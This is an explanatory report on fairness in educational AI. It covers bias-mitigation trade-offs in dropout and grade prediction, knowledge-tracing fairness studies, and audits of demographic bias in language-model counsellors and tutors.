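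Another method gave each group its own threshold so that about half of its members would be predicted to succeed. It made flagging rates almost equal and missed far fewer struggling students. But at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. Before the adjustment, the system flagged between 8% and 25% of most groups, which McConvey and colleagues consider closer to what advisers can manage.

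Two other methods are designed to help a disadvantaged group, so the developer has to specify which group that is. McConvey and colleagues built versions that automatically selected the smallest group. International students made up 42% of the students in the data and domestic students 58%, so both methods treated international students as disadvantaged.

The first method, called reject option, changes predictions close to the threshold. It marks borderline students in the chosen group as likely to succeed and other borderline students as at risk. The second method reduces bias by training a separate model to estimate how each prediction would change if the student belonged to the other group, then replacing some predictions for the chosen group.

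| Adjustment | Domestic students flagged | International students flagged | Unsuccessful domestic students missed | Unsuccessful international students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Reject option | 28.7% | 7.9% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Bias mitigation | 24.4% | 4.4% | 43.8% | 77.3% |

McConvey and colleagues describe international students as already advantaged, because the original model predicted success for more of them. Both bias mitigation methods widened that difference. But if a flag brings help, international students were at a disadvantage from the start, since the model missed more of those who were struggling. It flagged about 1,490 of the 17,738 international students in the test data, and bias mitigation then removed 706 of them from the list. If flags mainly bring stigma, being removed would benefit these students. Neither group sizes nor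 prediction rates alone are enough to determine which group needs help.

The researchers tried the two methods again, this time treating the group with the lower rate of predicted success as disadvantaged. Reject option now favoured domestic students, and the gap in flagging rates narrowed from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points. But the system missed 49.9% of struggling domestic students, up from 43.8%. Bias mitigation changed no predictions, because this version of the method worked only when the disadvantaged group was a minority.

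These error rates come from a replica, and McConvey and colleagues don't expect the exact figures to hold for other systems. But the methods will probably still depend on how someone defines disadvantage. Reports on other systems should also include both kinds of error and the number of students flagged, because improving any one of the three can make another worse.

### Which groups appear in the results

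An average can hide a large gap even when the test data are well balanced. Microsoft's product was 93.7% accurate overall on Buolamwini and Gebru's benchmark, but its error rate was 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men. It was 12.9% for people with darker skin and 0.7% for people with lighter skin. Breaking the results down by sex and skin type together shows that the product misclassified one in five darker-skinned women, which neither separate breakdown reveals.

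Some groups are too small for reliable figures. The Ontario college's records combine non-binary students, students who preferred not to give their gender and students with missing data into a single "unknown" category. Of the 42 students in this category in the test data, 18 succeeded. The model wrongly flagged six of those 18, or 33%, far above the rates for women and men. With so few students, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. None of the six adjustments improved results for this group without reclassifying large numbers of students.

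Other groups did not appear in the fairness results. The Ontario model used first-generation status to make predictions, but only 47% of students had reported it, so McConvey and colleagues could not compare the model's errors for first-generation students and others. If a report left out the category, readers might think there was no gap. Saying that the researchers could not measure any gap would be more accurate and would give the college a reason to collect better data.

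### Picking the winner

Even with a complete table of results, developers need a rule for choosing between models. Suppose a college has tested three models on two groups of equal size.

| Model | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Overall accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 95% | 88.5% | 13 points |
| 2 | 86% | 89% | 87.5% | 3 points |
| 3 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

The usual rule is to choose the model with the highest overall accuracy, which is model 1. Choosing the model with the smallest gap between groups selects model 3, although model 2 is better for both groups. A third rule is to choose the model that does best for its worst-served group, which is model 2. With model 2 instead of model 1, the college would lose one point of overall accuracy and gain four points in group A.

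Dang and colleagues looked for this kind of conflict in deep knowledge tracing, which uses neural networks to predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. They compared four designs: DKT, which processes a student's answers in sequence; DKVMN, which adds a separate memory for what the student knows; and SAKT and AKT, which learn which earlier answers to give most weight.

They used two public data sets. Eedi has 15.9 million answers to mathematics questions from 118,971 students, and OULAD has 166,875 assessment results from 19,822 students at Britain's Open University. On Eedi, AKT was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.807 compared with 0.757 to 0.765 for the other designs. It also had the largest gap between students who qualified for free school meals or similar support and those who did not. Its ABROCA, the area between the two groups' ROC curves, was 0.023, compared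 with 0.018 for each of the others.

To find out why, the researchers removed AKT's estimates of how difficult each individual question is and left everything else the same. The other designs lack these estimates and account only for the skill a question tests. Without them, AKT's AUC fell to 0.766 and its ABROCA to 0.018, so both the extra accuracy and the extra gap disappeared. Retraining the full model from three different random starting points barely changed its results, so chance in training is an unlikely explanation. The experiment doesn't show why the difficulty estimates help poorer students less.

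In Dang and colleagues' study, AKT very probably predicted poorer students' answers better than the three simpler designs did, and improved predictions even more for everyone else. AUC was 1.8 points lower for poorer students than for others under the simpler designs and 2.3 points lower under AKT, but AKT's overall AUC was at least 4 points higher. Some doubt remains because 71% of Eedi students had no record of whether they qualified for support. Still, the figures suggest a milder effect than Dang and colleagues describe when they write that disadvantaged groups "pay part of the bill" for AKT's accuracy. On this evidence, a company that rejected AKT to get the smaller gap would probably make predictions worse for both groups.

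The researchers acknowledge that the difference of 0.005 in ABROCA is small, and they do not claim that it harms students. The designs compare differently on other measures. At a 50% threshold, the larger of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates was about 9 percentage points for every design, and AKT was the best of the four by a very small margin, at 8.9 points. A developer could therefore choose or reject AKT on grounds of fairness, depending on the measure.

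The choice of data and labels also affected the gaps between groups. The gap between men and women was negligible on Eedi but larger on OULAD, where ABROCA was between 0.015 and 0.019. Dang and colleagues set the threshold for a correct answer on OULAD at 70, because almost everyone reached the Open University's pass mark of 40. When they tried 40, the gender gap roughly doubled, and a significant gap also appeared between students from poorer areas and others. At 60, the gender gap was no longer significant for any design.

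They also tested two standard methods of reducing bias. Reweighting gives more weight in training to examples whose combination of group and outcome is rarer than it would be if group and outcome were unrelated. Adversarial training adds a second network that predicts a student's group from the first network's internal calculations, and adjusts the first network to make those predictions less accurate. Neither method changed ABROCA by more than 0.0015 in any model that stayed accurate.

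In the one exception, adversarial training cut AKT's gender gap on OULAD from 0.019 to 0.004, but its AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711. Even that reduction could have been due to chance. In most cases the second network could not predict students' groups from the main model, so there was little information about groups for adversarial training to remove. The gap probably comes from somewhere else, perhaps the labels or what the data leave out. The researchers did not test other repairs, such as separate thresholds, which might still work.

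Averages over a whole course can also hide gaps on individual skills. When Dang and colleagues examined AKT's Eedi predictions for each of 195 skills, the largest ABROCA between poorer students and others was 0.122, over five times the overall figure. Small samples inflate such values, but up to 39 skills had gaps that were hard to explain by chance. A company could keep AKT and ask teachers to review its decisions on those skills.

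When developers compare many models, the one with the best score may have come out ahead just by luck. Suppose a college tests 20 models that would each miss 20% of a small group's dropouts in the long run. If its validation data include 100 such dropouts, each model's measured rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, the lowest of the 20 measured rates would average about 12.5%. Models tested on the same students tend to make similar mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller. Still, the college should measure the chosen model's error rates again on students whose data were not used to choose it.

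### Bias tests for language models

Developers of language models also choose which bias tests to run and publish. One of Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models, has sections on political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of even-handedness, which checks whether a model treats opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The company ran the test on six models with thousands of prompts.

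BBQ tests models with short scenes about people from different groups. In one scene, a 75-year-old and a 25-year-old might both be at a computer class, and the model is asked which of them was struggling. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks the older person may be relying on a stereotype. Another version adds that the younger person was struggling, and the model has to give that answer. Both versions are necessary because a model that always answered "can't tell" would get a perfect score if the test used only the first.

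Such tests are most useful for choosing a model when the models score differently. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the two models performed similarly to earlier ones on prompts about bias and integrity. That summary covers a whole area of testing, so it doesn't prove that BBQ scores no longer differ between models. But when scores are nearly the same, a school can't use them to choose between models, and the models may still be biased. For example, the 2025 hiring audit by Karvonen and Marks found that leading models still treated applicants differently by race and sex.

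Answering multiple-choice questions has little in common with most of what people ask chatbots to do. A model can decline to guess which person in a test question was struggling in a computer class, yet still write simpler explanations for students it assumes are low-income. Testing the model on writing explanations could detect this, but that takes more work than scoring fixed answers because someone must decide what makes one explanation worse than another.

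A test can also go wrong by treating every difference between groups as bias. International and domestic students who ask how many hours they may work during term can need different answers, because a visa may limit the hours. A model that gave both the same answer would seem fair but could lead the international student to break the law. Selecting models that give everyone identical answers would favour this mistake, so a good set of tests should include some questions where the right answer depends on the group and others where it does not.

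## What studies of educational systems have found

In 2021, Baker and Hawn reviewed just over 20 studies of particular models and groups of students to learn how often educational models are biased, and against whom. The models predicted dropout and grades, scored essays and speech, detected emotions or estimated what students knew. Most of the studies compared students by race, gender or nationality.

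Baker and Hawn concluded that models tend to work less well for groups they were not trained on. Ogan and colleagues used the way students sought help to predict how much they would learn. They built separate models for the Philippines, Costa Rica and the United States, and each was more accurate for students from its own country. Another study looked at models that predicted high school graduation and admission test scores. Models trained on students with no close relative in the military did moderately worse for students who had one, and vice versa.

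Yudelson and colleagues found that models trained on data from schools with many low-income students did slightly worse in other schools, while models trained on data from those other schools worked just as well in the low-income ones.

However, colleges usually train one model on all their students, and studies of such models disagree about whether men or women get worse predictions. Baker and Hawn report that four studies found worse results for men, one found worse results for women, and two found almost no difference. Baker and Hawn could not tell whether this variation was noise or whether some differences matter more in some settings. The individual studies suggest that both explanations are partly right, and they also measured different things.

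### Predicting low grades and dropout

Hu and Rangwala, in *Towards Fair Educational Data Mining* (2020), used ten years of records from George Mason University in Virginia to predict how students would do in 61 courses. They describe the task as predicting failure, but counted any grade below a B as "at risk". Their basic model used only a student's earlier grades. The table shows the difference between the rates at which two groups were flagged, averaged over the courses in each subject.

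| Subject | Black students in the data | Gap between men and women | Gap between black students and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil engineering | 27 of 450 | 8.4 points | 14.1 points |
| Electrical engineering | 66 of 671 | 9.8 points | 12.4 points |
| Computer science | 157 of 2,430 | 10.1 points | 10.9 points |
| Biology | 759 of 6,127 | 6.1 points | 10.0 points |
| Psychology | 694 of 5,110 | 1.9 points | 2.8 points |

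These gaps are in how often the model flagged students, not how often it was wrong. Men at the university had an average grade of 2.86 and women 3.15, so even a perfect model would probably have flagged more men. Baker and Hawn cite the study as evidence that the models performed worse for men and for black students, but Hu and Rangwala report accuracy only for all students combined.

Chance probably accounts for part of the racial gaps, which are largest in the subjects with the fewest black students. Hu and Rangwala set aside 15% of each course's data for testing, which would leave about four black students at most in a civil engineering course. Flagging one more of those four would change their rate by 25 percentage points. They also ignored which group had the higher rate when they averaged the gaps. As with ABROCA, this makes chance differences add up instead of cancelling out.

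The direction of the gender gap varied too. Men had lower grades overall, but in some courses women were more likely to be at risk. In one biology course the records showed more men at risk, yet the model predicted a higher average risk for women. Hu and Rangwala conclude that researchers working on fairness in educational data mining should design a model for each course. They also tried training one model for each group, with a penalty when the two models' predictions for the same student differed. This cut the gender gap to under 2 points in every subject, but accuracy in biology fell from 77% to 68%.

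In *Evaluation of Fairness Trade-offs in Predicting Student Success* (2020), Lee and Kizilcec used university records to predict whether students would get above-median grades in required courses. Their model showed gender and racial bias on two of three fairness measures. According to Baker and Hawn, the model did worse for men and for students from underrepresented racial groups, and adjusting its predictions afterwards improved several of the measures. An imperfect model cannot satisfy every fairness measure when base rates differ between groups, so the mixed result is not surprising.

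The dropout study by Yu and colleagues shows why the choice of measure matters for students. Their model for campus students was less accurate for first-generation students, those with high financial need and those who were neither white nor Asian. In these groups, it wrongly flagged a larger share of the students who stayed, but it also caught a larger share of those who left, and the gaps between groups were largest on this second measure. If a flag led to a call from an adviser, students in these groups who were going to leave would be more likely to get help.

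Base rates could explain much of this pattern. Among the campus students in the test data, 17.0% of those with high financial need dropped out, compared with 12.8% of others. A single threshold usually flags more students in a group with higher risk, so it catches more of that group's dropouts and produces more false alarms.

### Studies that found small gaps

In *Machine-Learned School Dropout Early Warning at Scale*, Christie, Jarratt and colleagues (2019) tested their own product, which predicts whether students in grades 6 to 12 will drop out, be held back or be expelled. They worked for Infinite Campus, which sells record-keeping software to American schools. They found only minor differences between groups, using about 3.2 million records from 32 states, each covering one student for one year.

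The model's AUC was between 0.925 and 0.940 for every racial group that Christie and colleagues named, 0.935 for girls and 0.941 for boys. With this much data, it is very unlikely that a large difference in AUC was missed by chance. But AUC measures only how well the model ranks students within a group. Christie and colleagues also reported how accurate the flags would be if the number of students flagged in each group equaled the number who needed a warning. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures.

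| Group | Students who needed a warning | AUC | Share of them missed | Share of other students wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6.5% | 0.927 | 38% | 2.6% |
| White | 13.4% | 0.937 | 31% | 4.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.7% | 0.925 | 28% | 7.2% |
| Black | 26.8% | 0.940 | 22% | 7.9% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 27.5% | 0.927 | 23% | 8.7% |

Among students who needed a warning, the model would miss Asian students far more often than black students. It would also wrongly flag black students three times as often as Asian students. Judged by AUC alone, the model would seem to work nearly equally well across groups, but its error rates could be seen as bias against either group, depending on what a flag leads to.

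Baker and Hawn suggest that the AUC gaps may be small because the model includes proxies for race. It uses averages for each student's school, district and postcode, which let it adjust to local patterns. The labels could also hide a problem, because expulsion counts as an outcome to predict. If schools expel black students for conduct they tolerate in others, the model scores better for predicting those expulsions.

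In *Fairness in Learning Analytics* (2020), Riazy and colleagues tested several models on an open data set from online courses. According to Baker and Hawn, accuracy for men and women differed by about one percentage point, and which group the models favoured depended on the algorithm. The models tended to overestimate disabled students' success, though the evidence that they were less accurate for this group was weak. Such overestimates could harm struggling disabled students by making them appear to be on track.

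Dang and colleagues describe an audit by Zambrano and colleagues, which also found that knowledge tracing and software that detects careless mistakes performed almost equally well across demographic groups. The MATHia study by Stinar and colleagues, however, found small average gaps between weaker and stronger readers but much larger ones on individual skills. If a program underestimates weaker readers on word problems and overestimates them on equations, the errors may cancel out in the average, but the students still get unnecessary practice on word problems and too little on equations. Giving some groups more weight in training barely helped, and Dang and colleagues found similar problems in newer knowledge-tracing models.

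The choice of algorithm can also affect how fair the predictions are. When Kai and colleagues predicted which students would stay in an online college programme, one type of decision tree treated racial groups much more equally than another. *Interpretable models do not compromise accuracy or fairness predicting college success* (2020) found that simple methods such as logistic regression were no more biased than complex ones, though some bias remained even in the fairest model.

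Gaps in error rates vary widely. In the graduation study by Anderson and colleagues, the clearest racial gap was 3 to 4 percentage points. In the replica of the Ontario college's system, the rate of missed students differed between men and women by over 15 points. A college therefore cannot assume that another college's result applies to its own students.

### Language models as counsellors

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* describes one of the largest tests of how language models advise students. The researchers told six models to act as experienced school counsellors and asked them about college plans, advanced classes, discipline and other decisions. Versions of each student's description differed only in a label, such as "low-income" or "Asian female", and one version had no label. The models gave 243,000 answers, each chosen from four options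 that the researchers scored from 1 to 4.

The researchers measured bias as the difference between a labelled student's average score and the unlabelled student's. Of 756 combinations of label, topic and amount of information, 111 showed a statistically significant difference. Family income had the most consistent effect. When the models received no other information about a student and had to suggest plans for after graduation, they scored low-income students 0.59 points below the unlabelled student and affluent students 0.39 points above. The gap between the two groups was almost one point, on a scale with three points between top and bottom.

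Concrete information reduced these differences. The average difference was 0.19 points when descriptions were vague, such as "hardworking and engaged", and 0.07 when they included figures for grades and attendance. A school could therefore reduce bias by giving a model a student's record instead of a general impression.

This did not work for every model. DeepSeek Reasoner still scored labelled students an average of 0.29 points higher when it had figures describing an average student. Information could also reverse a bias. When the models were asked to explain a student's difficulties and the description was vaguely positive, they attributed the difficulties to lack of effort more for immigrant students than for the unlabelled student. When the description instead gave average grades and attendance, their explanations were more sympathetic to immigrant students.

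Some results matched known biases among teachers, who tend to expect less of poor students and more of Asian students in mathematics. Teachers also tend to underestimate black students, but when the models had no information about a student beyond the label, their college advice for African American girls scored 0.37 points higher than their advice for an unlabelled student. The researchers suspect that later training against discrimination overcorrected.

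The comparison with an unlabelled student makes some of these results hard to interpret. When a description was vaguely negative, the models scored nearly every labelled group above the unlabelled student. If a model adds 0.3 points for any label, it treats the labelled groups equally, so the increase is not bias against any of them. The income result is stronger evidence of bias because the models moved the scores of poor and affluent students in opposite directions.

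Of the models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest gaps by income, while GPT-5.2 showed no significant average difference for 13 of the 14 labels. Averages over several topics can hide biases that cancel each other out, but a school choosing between these two models would still have had good reason to prefer GPT-5.2.

### Language models as tutors

A tutor makes many small decisions during a lesson, unlike a counsellor who gives a single answer. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five language-model tutors on 1,907 questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with another language model playing the student. For each question, the researchers changed only what they told the tutor about the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income.

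Another model then judged whether the tutor recognised mistakes, avoided giving away the answer, broke the problem into steps, suggested what to do next and corrected the student without discouraging them. Its judgements mostly matched those of three researchers on a sample of 180 tutor replies.

To compare lessons on the same question, the researchers used a measure that runs from 0, when neither group does better overall, to 1, when every difference favours the same group. They treated 0.10 as large enough to matter. The biggest gaps were in physics, where DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 0.28 for first language and 0.22 for immigration background. Gaps for gender and income were generally smaller.

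Better tutors were not consistently fairer. The gap for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest tutor, exceeded 0.10 in only one of 12 comparisons, while Qwen2.5 7B's did so in seven. But when the researchers gave only a student's name, Llama's gap in physics reached 0.21 for names that differed in both gender and ethnicity. A company that tested only explicit labels could have wrongly concluded that Llama was safe.

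Zhao and colleagues also compared Qwen with TutorRL, a version of the same model trained further to teach well. The gap in tone in physics fell from 0.29 to 0.16, but the overall gap for first language grew in all three subjects. A model trained to teach better therefore still needs to be tested again for bias.

These averages leave out the direction of each gap, so they show that a tutor taught two groups differently but not which group got the better lesson. Chance also raises them. GPT-5-mini taught only 150 of the physics questions because of the cost, and with 150 pairs of lessons even an unbiased tutor would average about 0.075, or close to 0.10 if half the pairs had equal scores. DeepSeek taught all 500 physics questions, so its gap of 0.28 is harder to explain by chance.

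Other audits have found differences in feedback and advice. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Warr and colleagues in which ChatGPT gave more authoritative feedback to students who seemed to belong to racial minorities. The counselling study cites research in which models favoured universities in richer countries when recommending where to study. It also cites a study of career advice for ten African countries in which the models' advice assumed a Western job market.

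### What tests with invented students can show

Invented students are useful because researchers can change one label in a student's description and keep everything else the same. If a model's advice consistently changes with the label, the label caused the change. Comparing real students would show this less clearly, because poorer and richer students also differ in their schooling, their grades and the questions they ask. Using invented students also avoids exposing real ones to bad teaching.

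But an AI tutor often won't know a student's family income or immigration background, so the results matter most for products that give the model a student's profile and when students mention these things themselves.

The tests can also miss problems that real students would have. In the main experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the simulated student had the same instructions whether or not the tutor believed that English was the student's first language. A real student who was still learning English might write sentences that the tutor misunderstood. The experiment could not detect such misunderstandings, even if they were the main reason the tutor served these students badly. Zhao and colleagues also note that simulated students differ from real ones in what mistakes they make, how persistent they are and how they ask for help.

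Results may depend on the instructions as well. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies of language models in education, cites evidence that telling a model to act as a teacher can change its tone and reasoning. Assigning a role has sometimes increased stereotyping. The counselling study gave its models one role and allowed only a single letter as an answer, so a chatbot that discusses a student's options at length might behave differently. A human counsellor might also reject the advice. The researchers say they would need to study models in use to tell whether the biases would harm students.

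### Unknown and known bias

Baker and Hawn distinguish unknown bias from known bias. A bias may be unknown because nobody has checked whether models work for a group, such as the children of migrant workers. They also call a bias unknown when researchers know that a problem exists but not where it occurs or how serious it is. They put even racism and sexism in educational software in this category because the findings were so scattered. They argue that developers need to understand a bias reasonably well to fix it, and may otherwise work on the wrong problem.

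Researchers have filled some of the gaps since 2021. Baker and Hawn found that almost every study had authors working in the United States. Later work includes the study of the Ontario college, Dang and colleagues' tests on British data, and audits of language models by teams in Poland and Switzerland. But the Polish team's invented students were all in American schools. Pan and Zhang point out in *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts* that researchers have also paid less attention to high schools than to colleges.

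There is still little evidence on Indigenous students. Baker and Hawn wrote that only Anderson and colleagues had included them, but they overlooked the results for American Indian and Alaska Native students in the study by Christie and colleagues. Those results suggest that a model with enough data can rank these students about as well as it ranks other students, but they come from one company's test of its own product in one country.

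Baker and Hawn knew of no study of non-binary or transgender students, and newer work has done little to fill that gap. The Ontario data put non-binary students in the same category as people with missing records, and both language-model audits used only male and female labels.

There is more evidence on disability, but it is mixed. Dang and colleagues found no significant gap for disabled students at the Open University, but their test data included only 327 of these students, with about seven predictions each, so they could have missed a real gap. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* found that disability was among the labels that most changed the explanations models gave. These findings do not contradict each other, because a model could predict disabled students' results accurately and still explain things to them badly.

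Companies have much of the data that could settle such questions but little reason to publish it. Baker and Hawn point to the risk of bad press and lawsuits, and to the American clearinghouses that rate educational products. These clearinghouses rate a product as effective or not in general, so a company gains little by showing which students its product works for. Some school districts have begun to ask for evidence from students like their own, which could change this. Baker and Hawn also suggest that education agencies should require companies to let selected independent researchers inspect their algorithms.

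The largest gap in the evidence is how these systems affect students. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction*, the evaluation of Wisconsin's warning system, notes that earlier studies of such systems were mostly small and short-term, with inconclusive results on graduation. In a chapter for the OECD, Bowers cites a trial that found no significant difference in course failures or credits earned. If warnings help the students who receive them, missing more students in one group could mean that more of its members drop out; otherwise, it may do that group little harm. The prediction studies tested their models on past records, so they could not show whether warnings help.
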